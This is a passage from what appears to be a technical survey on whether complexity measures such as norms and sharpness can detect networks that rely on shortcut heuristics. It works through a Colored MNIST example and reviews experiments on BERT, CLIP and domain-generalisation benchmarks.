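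Other measures have the same value for all three solutions. Every margin is 1 in each solution, so any summary of the margins is the same. If we add the same small change ν to the weights of each solution, an example with features x and label y has a new margin of 1 + y × (ν · x), whichever solution we started from. The training loss therefore changes by the same amount in all three cases, and the solutions are equally sharp, provided the permitted changes do not depend on the size of the weights. A PAC-Bayes bound then ranks the solutions by norm, so it also puts the shortcut first.

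Sharpness can be just as uninformative in networks with a hidden layer. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied inputs made of d numbers, each +1 or −1, where the label is the product of the first two. For two-layer networks with a bias in the first layer, they prove that the flattest solutions include one that memorises the training set and fails on every other input, and one that makes no errors. Without the bias, all the flattest solutions generalise, given enough data. These failures occur on P and involve no heuristic, so sharpness may fail to detect even the memorisation of single examples.

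### The exceptions leave a trace, the rule does not

Leave-one-out scores behave similarly to the norm. A regular example, like the green 3 in Colored MNIST, scores 0 because the classifier can learn the same rule from the other 89. If we remove an exception and retrain to get another shortcut solution, the exception scores 1, because the new classifier has no weight on its private coordinate to correct the shortcut and so gets it wrong.

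Ten scores of 1 and ninety of 0 average 0.1, which matches the gap of 10 points. The scores identify the ten exceptions but not the rule that causes the errors on Q. Deleting those ten examples as probable labelling mistakes would remove the only evidence against the shortcut. After retraining, the shortcut solution would have a squared norm of 1 instead of 41, but its accuracy on Q would still be 10%.

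More generally, with k exceptions the squared norm of the shortcut solution is 1 + 4k. It is 61 for fifteen exceptions and 65 for sixteen, so the intended rule has the smaller norm only when there are at least sixteen. Among classifiers that rely on the shortcut, the norm increases with the number of times the shortcut failed in training, and it is lowest, at 1, when the shortcut never failed. If the shortcut also holds throughout P, that solution is always right on P, and no amount of data from P can reveal that it relies on the shortcut.

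### Why training often reaches the same preference

The three solutions are hand-made, and training might not find any of them. But if a linear classifier can fit all the data, gradient descent on cross-entropy provably approaches, up to scale, the max-margin solution, which is the smallest-norm classifier with all margins at least 1.

In the worked example, the max-margin solution is a mixture with a squared norm of about 23.3, lower than that of any of the three hand-made solutions. For a regular example, the shortcut contributes about 0.50 to the margin and the intended feature about 0.36, and small weights on the private coordinates make up the rest. When the shortcut fails on a fresh example, it outweighs the intended feature and the prediction is wrong. The mixture therefore has the same accuracy as the shortcut solution, 90% on P and 10% on Q.

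The same calculation for other numbers of exceptions gives:

| Exceptions among 100 examples | Squared norm of max-margin solution | Contribution of shortcut | Contribution of intended feature | Accuracy on Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 10 | 23.3 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 14 | 27.6 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 100% |
| 50 | 39.0 | 0 | 0.61 | 100% |

The classifiers with larger norms do better on Q because the exceptions that make the shortcut less useful also make the training set harder to fit. Someone who chose the smallest norm among these four would get the classifier that relies most on the shortcut.

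Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proved in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that this kind of preference can make a classifier fail badly on the exceptions. In their linear model, each example has a noisy intended feature, a much less noisy shortcut feature and many noise coordinates. With enough noise coordinates, the noise in any two examples is nearly unrelated, so the classifier can use an example's noise to memorise that example, much as it can use the private coordinates above.

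A classifier that uses the shortcut needs to memorise only the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues show that such a classifier can have a squared norm of at most a constant plus a multiple of the number of exceptions. Noise makes the intended feature misleading for some examples, so a classifier that uses only that feature must memorise a fixed fraction of all the examples, and its squared norm grows with the size of the training set. If exceptions are rare enough, the classifier that uses the shortcut has the smaller norm. In the theorem, at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, and the max-margin classifier misclassifies at least two thirds of new examples from its worst group.

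They found the matching pattern in image classifiers. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA and gave extra weight to the rare groups, such as blond men. The narrowest network could not fit all the training data, and its error on the worst group was 25.6%. Networks wide enough to reach zero training error had worst-group errors above 60%, although their average error was lower than the narrowest network's. These wider networks had evidently fitted the blond men in the training set in a way that did not carry over to new ones.

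Sagawa and colleagues also tested the explanation by discarding examples from the larger groups until all groups were the same size, which left only 3.4% of CelebA. A large network trained on what remained had a worst-group error of 15.1%. In the worked example, the equivalent is to discard 80 of the 90 regular examples. The max-margin solution then gives the shortcut no weight and is always right on Q, and its squared norm falls to 15.2. This time the better classifier has the smaller norm, but only because it has fewer examples to fit.

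### Shortcuts when the intended feature is perfect

In Sagawa and colleagues' model, the shortcut carries information that the noisy intended feature lacks. But networks also rely on shortcuts when the intended feature should be enough, such as using a grass background to recognise a cow despite its visible shape. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) therefore studies tasks in which the intended features completely determine the label.

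In the simplest such task, the intended feature is y and the shortcut is a second number that usually has the same sign. All the data lie on four points, and the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut however often the signs agree. Real images differ because fitting more of them with the intended features takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed this in handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They suspect, but do not prove, that it happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images.

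That growth gives the classifier a cheaper option than using the intended features throughout. It can use the shortcut for the many regular examples and the intended features for the few exceptions. Let r be the norm needed to fit only the exceptions with the intended features, divided by the norm needed to fit everything with them. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight w in the max-margin classifier satisfies

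1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r = 0.04, for instance, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then changes the margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example that had a margin of 1. As exceptions become more common, r approaches 1 and the upper limit on w approaches zero.

Nagarajan and colleagues identify another cause, unrelated to the smallest norm. At the start of training, each step moves the weights towards any feature that correlates with the label on average, including the shortcut. If the max-margin solution does not use the shortcut, gradient descent removes this early contribution, but extremely slowly, in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. To isolate the effect, they took a dataset in which the shortcut was uninformative and duplicated the examples where it agreed with the label until those outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicating examples does not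 change which solution has the smallest norm, but networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the shortcut.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the worked example. Its shortcut holds for 90% of P and 10% of Q, and is ten times as large as the intended feature, which is perfectly reliable. The other 298 coordinates are noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples fitted all of them, but its accuracy on Q was below 40%. It was right on about 90% of fresh examples where the shortcut held and about 30% of fresh examples where it didn't. These figures imply an error of about 16% on P and 64% on Q, so the shift term accounts for three quarters of the error on Q.

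The classifier has fewer weights than training examples and no private coordinates, so it instead memorises exceptions by adding their noise vectors together, each multiplied by its label. With d coordinates, this raises the margins of the exceptions by an amount that grows with d, while the disturbance to the other examples grows only with √d. Puli and colleagues prove that, if exceptions are rare enough and the shortcut and d are large enough, the max-margin classifier depends more on the shortcut than on the intended feature. A low ratio of weights to examples therefore does not prevent this failure.

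They reject the common explanation that networks learn shortcuts because shortcuts improve predictions on P. In their task, the intended feature alone gives perfect predictions on P, so the shortcut adds nothing. They attribute shortcut learning to the preference for a small norm instead. The common explanation does hold elsewhere. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off for regression between reliance on a shortcut and test loss on P, so a shortcut can lower the error on P, which is what complexity measures try to predict.

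To discourage shortcuts, Puli and colleagues train for equal margins on all examples, because a network that relies on a shortcut tends to have larger margins on regular examples than on exceptions. They prove that, when there are fewer coordinates than examples, only the intended rule in their task gives every example the same margin. Unequal margins can't serve as a warning sign in the worked example, because the private coordinates allow any pattern of outputs and all three solutions have equal margins. Puli and colleagues also say that equal margins no longer determine a unique solution once a model has more weights than examples, as most modern networks do. Even so, their training methods raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%.

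### Features that training learns quickly

The smallest norm is probably not the whole explanation. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analyses training through the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. The kernel divides what a network can learn into separate patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ. The remaining error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. For linear networks on clustered data, the paper shows that features shared by large groups of examples have larger eigenvalues. Shortcut features are shared this widely when most of the training data follow the shortcut.

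In the worked example, all weights start at zero, so the first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of y times its feature. This average is 0.8 for the shortcut, 0.125 for the intended feature and 0.01 in size for each private coordinate. Because the intended feature also has small values, the shortcut contributes about 51 times as much to the output as the intended feature does after this step.

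Lim and colleagues also show that a shortcut can dominate the trained classifier even when a penalty like the one in one of Puli and colleagues' methods keeps the margins from growing, and they conclude that the preference for a large margin is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. In their theory, the shortcut's influence depends on how much the examples within each cluster vary, and it disappears when the clusters are very tight.

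Learning speed matters in nonlinear networks too. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained two-layer networks on strings of +1s and −1s. In one version, the label was the product of ten entries, and the shortcut was the product of four others. The networks took longer to learn the intended rule when the shortcut was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. With unlimited fresh data, they eventually learned the rule perfectly, even when the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time, but they kept the units that computed the shortcut. A measure based on all the weights therefore includes those units, whether or not they still determine the output.

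### Separate limits for error on P and error on Q

A theorem from 2026 shows that two different properties of a model can control its error on P and its error on Q. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, study models that repeat a step of computation k times before answering. They write the model's output as the sum of a structured part and a shortcut part, and training minimises the squared error on P plus a penalty on each part. The theorem has the form

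error on P ≤ δ, and C₁ε ≤ error on Q ≤ C₂(ε + ρ).

Here δ is the lowest total of error and penalty that the shortcut part can reach alone, ε is the lowest error on P that the structured part can reach alone, and ρ is an upper limit on the penalty for that fit. C₁ and C₂ are constants. If a shortcut fits P well, the error on P is small even if the structured part can't fit P well. The error on Q can be small only if the structured part fits well.

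The result assumes that the structured part has similar errors on P and Q, that the shortcut part helps little on Q with whatever the structured part has missed, and that the penalty limits the size of the shortcut part's outputs. Xue and colleagues also let the model train on the whole of P rather than a sample from it, so there is no generalisation gap, and any difference between the errors on P and Q is part of the shift term.

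In the numerical example, an input is a string of eight numbers, each +1 or −1. Strings in P begin with +1 and strings in Q begin with −1. The correct answer is twice the second number. The structured part can multiply a number by at most 1.1 per repetition, so it needs eight repetitions to double it. The shortcut part can store a separate answer for each of the 128 strings in P. The error on P is below 0.006 for any number of repetitions. The error on Q is at least 0.81 with one repetition and at most 0.056 with eight or more.

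This "shortcut" is a lookup table, which most people would call memorisation. It leaves no gap because P contains no strings outside the table. The theorem also covers heuristics that meet the assumptions.

Xue and colleagues found the same separation when they trained transformers that pass their input repeatedly through one block of weights. The task was to follow four jumps backwards through a sequence of symbols, and P and Q differed in the positions that the jumps reached. Accuracy on P was close to 100% with about two passes, but accuracy on Q kept improving up to about 44 passes. The two-pass and 44-pass models have the same number of weights and almost the same error on P, so neither number could be used to predict which does better on Q.

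### When the heuristic is harder to represent

Complexity measures can rank models correctly if the heuristic needs a more complex solution than the intended rule. The worked example shows this if we exchange the sizes of its two features, so that the intended feature is y and the shortcut is 0.125 times its former value. The intended rule then has a squared norm of 1 and the shortcut solution has 64 + 10 × 4 = 104, while pure memorisation still has 100. From lowest to highest norm, the order is the intended rule, pure memorisation and the shortcut. Their order by error on Q is the same, so τ is 1.

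Xue and colleagues' example is also of this kind. With eight repetitions, the structured solution needs a squared norm of about 1.2, whereas a complete lookup table needs 512, so a norm would correctly favour the structured solution. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that some natural-looking shortcuts may escape the penalty, in which case more repetitions may not help. A penalty on the norm would hardly discourage the shortcut in the original worked example, which has a weight of 1.

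Even if the features are equally easy to use, training may favour the intended feature over the shortcut. If both had size 1 in the worked example, a single exception among the hundred would make the max-margin solution favour the intended feature. In *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2023) similarly found that small networks trained in the ordinary way on four well-separated clusters of points were robust to the spurious correlation until about 99% of the training data contained it. Networks of a fixed size relied more on the shortcut when the intended boundary was more complicated.

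Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will change from one rule to another. They treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible:

total length = bits to describe the rule + bits to describe the labels, given the rule.

Exceptions to the shortcut add to the last term, much as each one adds 4 to the squared norm. A shortcut that is wrong 10% of the time adds about 0.47 bits per example. If a perfect intended rule takes 470 more bits to describe than the shortcut, its total description becomes the shorter one at about 1,000 examples. If the shortcut is wrong only 1% of the time, this happens at about 5,800 examples. In the worked example, a training set of 160 with the same 10% share of exceptions would contain 16, enough to give the intended rule the smaller norm.

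Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits that carried two unreliable cues, a simple colour and a watermark from a large collection of random patterns. Across their experiments, the training set sizes at which they predicted networks would change rules correlated at 0.976 with the sizes at which the networks did. As the training set grew, networks switched from using the colour to using the digit's shape. With the watermarks, they relied on shape at intermediate sizes and switched to the watermarks once they had enough data to learn the patterns. A measure that favoured simpler solutions would rank the networks that use shape above those that use watermarks. That ranking is correct for Q, even though the watermarks allow better predictions on P.

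This favourable case may not be typical. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines core features as strictly correct and shortcuts as easy to learn but misleading. It proves that core features are unique, while shortcuts are ubiquitous. If a task offers many heuristics, only one needs to be simpler than the intended rule, and reliable enough on P, for a complexity measure to rank the wrong network higher.

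## Experiments on models that differ in the heuristics they use

To test whether heuristics make complexity measures misleading in trained networks, researchers need models that rely on a heuristic to different degrees. They can plant a heuristic in the training data at several strengths, or train one model many times and use the differences that arise by chance. Planting gives more control, but each model has a different training set, which alone can change the measures.

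### Five sets of models

Bansal and colleagues mostly built the heuristics into the data themselves. For Colored MNIST, they trained fully connected networks with three layers and about 232,000 weights, ten for each value of the heuristic strength α. α is probably the fraction of images coloured to match their label, with the rest coloured at random, because accuracy on the validation set fell as α rose. If the rest all had the wrong colour, colour would be as informative at α = 0 as at α = 1.

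Shuffled MNIST is the corresponding set for example-level memorisation. Its networks are similar, but they classify all ten digits, and the experimenters varied β instead of α.

For two more sets, they used DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, already trained on a large amount of general text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. In Shuffled IMDb, they shuffled the labels of 25,000 reviews. In Sentiment Adjectives, they kept only reviews that contained a word from a list of positive adjectives, such as "great", or a list of negative ones, such as "awful", but not both. The adjective matched the reviewer's verdict in 67% of the remaining reviews, which numbered about 6,000. They then relabelled a fraction α of the other 33% to match the adjective.

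Under this relabelling, the true sentiment fits every label at α = 0 and the adjective fits every label at α = 1, but neither rule fits them all in between. At α = 0.5, about 1,000 labels contradict the adjective and about 1,000 others contradict the true sentiment, so the network has to memorise about 1,000 labels to fit the training set, whichever rule it follows. The need for example-level memorisation therefore peaks halfway along the series.

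The heuristic in Bias-in-Bios occurs naturally. The dataset contains around 400,000 short biographies, and the task is to predict each person's occupation. Most of the professors are men, for example, so a model can use signs of gender as a shortcut. The models are copies of RoBERTa, a larger language model, fine-tuned on different versions of the data. Some versions balance the genders within each occupation, and some leave out pronouns and other signs of gender.

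Bansal and colleagues judged these models by three scores. Compression measures how easily a second classifier can detect gender from the model's internal activity. The true-positive-rate gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model recognises members of an occupation. The sufficiency gap is the difference between men and women in how often the model is right when it assigns them that occupation.

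### The norms' results

For the four planted or shuffled sets, Kendall's τ between each norm and accuracy on the validation set was:

| Measure | Shuffled MNIST | Shuffled IMDb | Colored MNIST | Sentiment Adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Frobenius norm | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Path norm | 1.00 | not computed | 0.80 | not computed |

The experiments left out the path norm for DistilBERT because there is no established way to compute it for a transformer, the kind of network most language models are based on.

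The 2-norm fits the claim that norms detect memorised examples but not heuristics, but the path norm does not, since it does almost as well on Colored MNIST as on Shuffled MNIST. The Frobenius norm fits the claim even less well, because it reaches 0.80 on a planted heuristic but ranks the models in exactly the wrong order on Shuffled IMDb, even though norms are supposed to detect shuffled labels. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless name the Frobenius norm as one of the two that do reasonably well on example-level memorisation. They also say that a high Frobenius norm "could mean anything depending on the dataset and model", which fits their figures better.

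On Shuffled IMDb, the 2-norm and the Frobenius norm rank the same five models in opposite orders. If both added up the squares of all the weights, they would give the same ranking, apart from any effect of bias terms. At least one must therefore be defined differently, perhaps as a spectral norm or a product over layers, but the appendix gives no formula for either. The norms are also hard to interpret because they mostly reflect DistilBERT's pretrained weights, which fine-tuning with a small learning rate changes only slightly.

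The direction of the comparison is also uncertain. A positive τ for a norm would normally mean that models with larger norms do worse. But Bansal and colleagues report positive values for entropy, one of their own measures of neuron activity, on both kinds of set, although heuristics lower entropy and memorised examples raise it. They must therefore have reversed the expected direction between the two kinds. If they did the same for the norms, the path norm's 0.80 on Colored MNIST would mean that networks relying on colour had smaller path norms, much as in the worked example with a hundred training examples. Someone would then need to know which kind of memorisation to expect before they could use the path norm to rank models correctly.

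Even a perfect detector of example-level memorisation could have a τ of 0 on Sentiment Adjectives, as the 2-norm did. A measure that counted the labels the network had to memorise would have values of 0, about 500, 1,000, 500 and 0 at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Of the ten pairs of models, four would be in the right order, four in the wrong order and two tied, so τ would be 0. Bansal and colleagues report only the rankings, not the norms, so we cannot check whether the 2-norm followed this pattern.

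On Bias-in-Bios, the 2-norm has a τ of 0.33 with compression, 0.60 with the true-positive-rate gap and 0.87 with the sufficiency gap. It does better on both gaps than either of the activity measures proposed by Bansal and colleagues. The Frobenius norm is close to uninformative, with values of −0.20, 0.07 and 0.07. Among the heuristic experiments, the 2-norm therefore does best on the only set with a natural heuristic, which goes against the general claim. However, the three scores rank the models' bias somewhat differently, with a τ of 0.73 between the two gaps and 0.47 between compression and either gap.

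### What a ranking of five models can prove

Each ranking in the table contains only five models, one for each value of α or β. Training several networks for each value makes the averages more reliable but does not add models to the ranking.

Five models can be ordered in 120 ways, and if a measure were unrelated to accuracy, each ordering would be equally likely. A τ of 0.8 or more allows at most one misordered pair. Only the perfect ordering and the four that swap two neighbours meet this condition, which is 5 of 120, or about 4%. A single τ of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence that a measure works, especially in a table of ten values. However, six of the ten values are 0.8 or higher, and chance would produce only 0.4 such values on average, so the norms evidently do respond to something in these models.

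Low values of τ are even weaker evidence, because a useless measure has a τ between −0.2 and 0.2 about half the time, and a useful measure can easily fall in that range too. If one of the five models moves from one end of the ranking to the other, four pairs change order and τ changes by 0.8. One unusual model could therefore explain why the 2-norm's τ is 0.80 on Shuffled MNIST but 0.00 on Sentiment Adjectives.

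The 4% is also correct only if a useless measure orders the models at random. In these experiments, the models form a series along which α or β increases in equal steps. Any quantity that rises or falls steadily along the series has a τ of 1 or −1, whatever the reason for the trend. The final training loss, for example, might do so only because some training sets are harder to fit. If such a quantity is equally likely to rise or fall, it has a 50% chance of a perfect score. The Frobenius norm appears to be such a quantity, since its τ is 1.00 on one shuffled set and −1.00 on the other.

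Bias-in-Bios provides slightly more evidence. The τ values there are multiples of 1/15, which suggests that six models were ranked. Six models can be ordered in 720 ways, and only six of those orderings (0.8%) have a τ of 0.87 or more. Of the results on heuristics, the one least likely to be due to chance is therefore one in which a norm ranked the models well.

### One hundred copies of BERT

A better test would hold the training data fixed and use many more models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained a suitable set for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, although they were not studying generalisation measures. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights, with the same data and settings. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

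The task was natural language inference. Given two sentences, the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The training data came from MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, in which some simple heuristics often give the right answer. To test for these heuristics, McCoy and colleagues used a dataset called HANS, which contains pairs for which each heuristic is right and pairs for which it is wrong:

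| Heuristic | What it assumes | A pair for which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A sentence implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | A sentence implies any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | A sentence implies any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

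On fresh MNLI pairs, all 100 models had an accuracy between 83.6% and 84.8%. Every model was right on the same 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs and wrong on the same 526. But for HANS pairs on which lexical overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The range was wider for some kinds of sentence, such as 0% to 66% when the second sentence just swapped the subject and object of the first.

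These models differ mainly in how far they rely on the heuristic. Even the best ones have not replaced it with knowledge of grammar, since no model was right on more than 4% of passive sentences like the one about the doctor and the actor. Error on P is nearly the same for every model, so the generalisation gap cannot explain the differences on HANS, and nearly all the variation is in the shift term. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that fit the training data equally well, and that the random initial weights and the order of examples determine which one a model reaches. If so, a measure of the shape of the minimum, such as sharpness, might distinguish the models.

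### Sharpness of the BERT models

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues ran this test on 50 of the 100 models, chosen at random. They measured adaptive sharpness by searching for the weight changes that raised the training loss most, with each weight allowed to change by at most 0.05% of its size. Because the limit is proportional to each weight's size, rescaling the weights without changing what the network computes leaves the measure unchanged. They also computed a version that first puts every model's output scores on a common scale.

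The rank correlation between sharpness and error was never above 0.04 on MNLI or on any of three parts of HANS, and it was slightly negative in some cases.

Of the four comparisons, only the one with lexical overlap is a strong test. On MNLI, the models' accuracies span only 1.2 points. Two models typically disagree on about 7% of the test pairs, so the choice of test pairs alone can shift the difference between their accuracies by about a quarter of a point. Even a perfect measure might score poorly against such a noisy ranking. Nearly every model did poorly on the other two HANS heuristics. Where these heuristics give the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 1% to 14% for subsequence and from 3% to 24% for constituent. Error for lexical overlap varied much more, from 45% to 95%, but sharpness was no better at predicting that error than the others.

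This result is much stronger evidence than any τ from five models. If a measure orders models at random, its τ has a standard deviation of about 0.41 for five models and 0.10 for fifty. A correlation of 0.04 among fifty models is consistent with a weak relationship, but it practically rules out one strong enough to be useful for choosing a model.

However, Andriushchenko and colleagues did not run a matching experiment with memorised examples. They left out models trained on noisy labels because changing the labels changes the loss whose shape they wanted to compare. We therefore do not know whether adaptive sharpness would have detected memorised labels in BERT. If it would not have, we cannot attribute its failure on HANS to heuristics in particular.

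### Where sharpness fails without a planted heuristic

That possibility is worth taking seriously, because Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness often fails on P too. They examined 56 vision transformers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness did not identify the better models. Without the common scale for the output scores, the flattest models tended to have the highest error on ImageNet and on three variants of it with different kinds of images.

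They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on far more data than ImageNet contains. All but one had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. The flatter versions did consistently worse on sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs. Sketches lack colour and natural texture, so some of these errors may come from relying on those cues, although nobody measured this.

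Their explanation is that sharpness mostly reflects training settings, especially the learning rate. A high learning rate tends to produce a flatter solution, and may also improve generalisation when training starts from scratch. But in fine-tuning, a high learning rate overwrites more of what the model learned in pretraining, including features that work on new kinds of image. The relationship between sharpness and error can therefore reverse even if sharpness still varies with the learning rate in the same way.

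A simple model shows why no single definition of sharpness can be right for every task. Suppose that a network computes u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ + … from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and write βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ for the total weight on input i. With a suitable scaling, and for simple data with uncorrelated inputs, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that

average-case sharpness = |β₁| + |β₂| + …, and worst-case sharpness = the largest |βᵢ|.

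If only a few inputs matter to the task, a small sum is a good sign, because the network has ignored most of the irrelevant ones. If every input matters a little, a small maximum is a better sign. The two definitions can rank the same networks in opposite orders. Among 200 such networks trained on a task with few relevant inputs, even the definition suited to this task had a τ of only about 0.8.

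Sharpness can also rise for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained networks on artificial data and made the boundary between two classes progressively tighter. The networks still generalised perfectly, but their minima became sharper. In image classifiers, common techniques against overfitting, such as weight decay and data augmentation, often led to both sharper minima and better generalisation.

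They conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function the network has learned. This would make sharpness misleading in the case that matters most for heuristics. If the intended rule needs a tighter boundary than the heuristic, a network that has learned the rule will be sharper than one that has learned the heuristic, even if it hasn't memorised anything.

### Predicting error on unseen domains

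Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) ran the largest experiment on data from new sources, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained more than 12,000 image classifiers on three datasets, each divided into several domains. The domains are digits rotated by different angles in RotatedMNIST, different collections of photographs in VLCS, and photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object in PACS. They trained each model on some domains and tested it on another, with 100 random choices of training settings for each combination.

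They then compared about 40 measures with error on the unseen domain, using Spearman's ρ, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. They also tested whether a measure improved predictions that already used error on fresh data from the training domains, which is error on P:

| Measure | ρ with error on Q | ρ when combined with error on P |
|---|---|---|
| Error on P | 0.712 | – |
| Path norm | 0.390 | 0.712 |
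| Sharpness | 0.117 | 0.713 |
| Uncertainty of predictions on unlabelled images from Q | 0.734 | 0.812 |

Once error on P is known, the path norm adds nothing and sharpness adds almost nothing. Vedantam and colleagues conclude that the path norm is informative mainly because it predicts error on P. We would expect this from a measure that responds to the generalisation gap but not to the shift term.

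Even the path norm's 0.390 is less favourable than it looks, because Vedantam and colleagues reversed the sign of any measure that correlated negatively with error to make all the values positive. They note in the appendix that the path norm was one of these. Models with higher path norms had lower error on the unseen domain, the opposite of what the theory behind the measure predicts. Following the theory and choosing the model with the lowest path norm would on average have been worse than choosing at random.

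Error on P does well here partly because the training settings varied so much. A learning rate far too high produces a model that is bad on every domain, so its error on P is high too. The BERT models were almost equally good on P, so their error on P did not provide this information. Vedantam and colleagues also found that error on Q varied considerably among models with similar error on P, and a new measure would have to explain this variation.

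The measure in the table that best predicted this variation uses images from Q but not their labels. Its performance also depended on the dataset. It was a better predictor than error on P for rotated digits (0.853 against 0.744), but not for VLCS or PACS.

Nobody planted a heuristic in these datasets or checked which features the models used. A classifier that relies on photographic texture would probably fail on sketches, and this may explain part of the error on PACS. A model may fail on rotated digits simply because it has never seen a digit at that angle.

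### Corrupted images

In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) repeated the kind of test that Jiang and colleagues had run on clean images. They trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on two altered versions of its test images. CIFAR-10-C adds corruptions such as noise and blur, and CIFAR-10-P contains sequences of small disturbances.

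For clean images, they compared each measure with the generalisation gap. For altered images, they compared it with the difference between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images, which is the gap plus the shift term. Their score is a version of Ψ, the stricter of Jiang and colleagues' two scores. Averaged over the three architectures, the results were:

| Measure | Clean images | Corrupted images | Disturbance sequences |
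|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 0.030 | −0.041 | −0.072 |
| "Path norm" | 0.138 | −0.017 | −0.058 |
| Sharpness | 0.125 | 0.190 | 0.292 |
| Adaptive sharpness | 0.194 | 0.143 | 0.237 |
| Sensitivity of the loss to the input | −0.032 | 0.175 | 0.225 |

For convolutional networks, Nakai and colleagues use "path norm" to refer to a substitute measure, the sum of the logarithms of the layers' Frobenius norms, which gives the same ranking as the product of those norms. This measure had some success on clean images but none on altered ones, whereas sensitivity to the input had some success only on altered images. Success on clean images was therefore not a reliable guide to success on altered images.

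Sharpness carried over fairly well, unlike in the results for BERT and CLIP. The two findings are compatible because Nakai and colleagues tested small convolutional networks without pretraining. They also used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 groups, aiming for the smallest drop from training accuracy to accuracy on altered images. Scores ranged from 0 for the best choice in the group to 1 for the worst. The best version of sharpness scored 0.132, accuracy on clean validation images 0.178, and random choice 0.394, though the uncertainty ranges for sharpness and clean accuracy overlap.

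A small drop doesn't imply high accuracy, because a network that has learned little has low accuracy to begin with. The drop also includes the ordinary generalisation gap. When Nakai and colleagues isolated the shift term by subtracting accuracy on altered images from accuracy on clean test images, the relationships were generally weaker.

Corrupting an image, for example by blurring it, makes the object harder to see but does not reverse a link between some other feature and the label, as recolouring the digits does. The two kinds of failure can still overlap, because a network that relies on fine texture might suffer more from blur than one that relies on shape. Nakai and colleagues did not examine which features their networks used, so their results are indirect evidence about heuristics. The results show that a ranking validated on P can fail on Q, and that whether it fails depends on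 the measure and the kind of shift.

### What the experiments jointly show

The claim about heuristics is that a measure detects memorised examples but misses heuristics. Only Bansal and colleagues test both parts of this claim with the same measures. Their results support the claim for the 2-norm on planted heuristics, contradict it for that norm on Bias-in-Bios, and are hard to interpret for the other norms. Each ranking has only five or six models, so the results cannot establish a general difference between memorising examples and memorising heuristics.

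The BERT experiment gives much stronger evidence for the second part, but only for sharpness, which also predicts ordinary test error poorly. Its failure on HANS may therefore not be specific to heuristics. The results from unseen domains suggest a more specific cause for the path norm's failure, which is that it adds almost no information about error on Q beyond what error on P already provides.

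These experiments justify distrusting a measure when the only evidence for it is that it ranks models well on P. They do not show that measures which detect memorised examples generally miss heuristics, because no study here tested the same measure on both memorisation and heuristics with enough models. Part of this gap would be easy to fill, since the weights of all 100 BERT models are public and anyone could compute their norms and compare the rankings with error on HANS. A matching set of models with memorised labels would require new training.

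## Models that memorise examples and heuristics together

A network can rely on a heuristic and memorise examples at the same time, as the shortcut solution in the worked example did when it memorised its ten exceptions. A single number then has to reflect two faults in the same weights. Memorising the exceptions can also let the network keep using the heuristic.

### Memorised exceptions keep a heuristic in place

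*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear classifier whose inputs contain an intended feature and a shortcut that matches the label in 90% of the training examples. The shortcut has larger values, so the classifier learns it first. In one version, each input also contains noise unique to that example.

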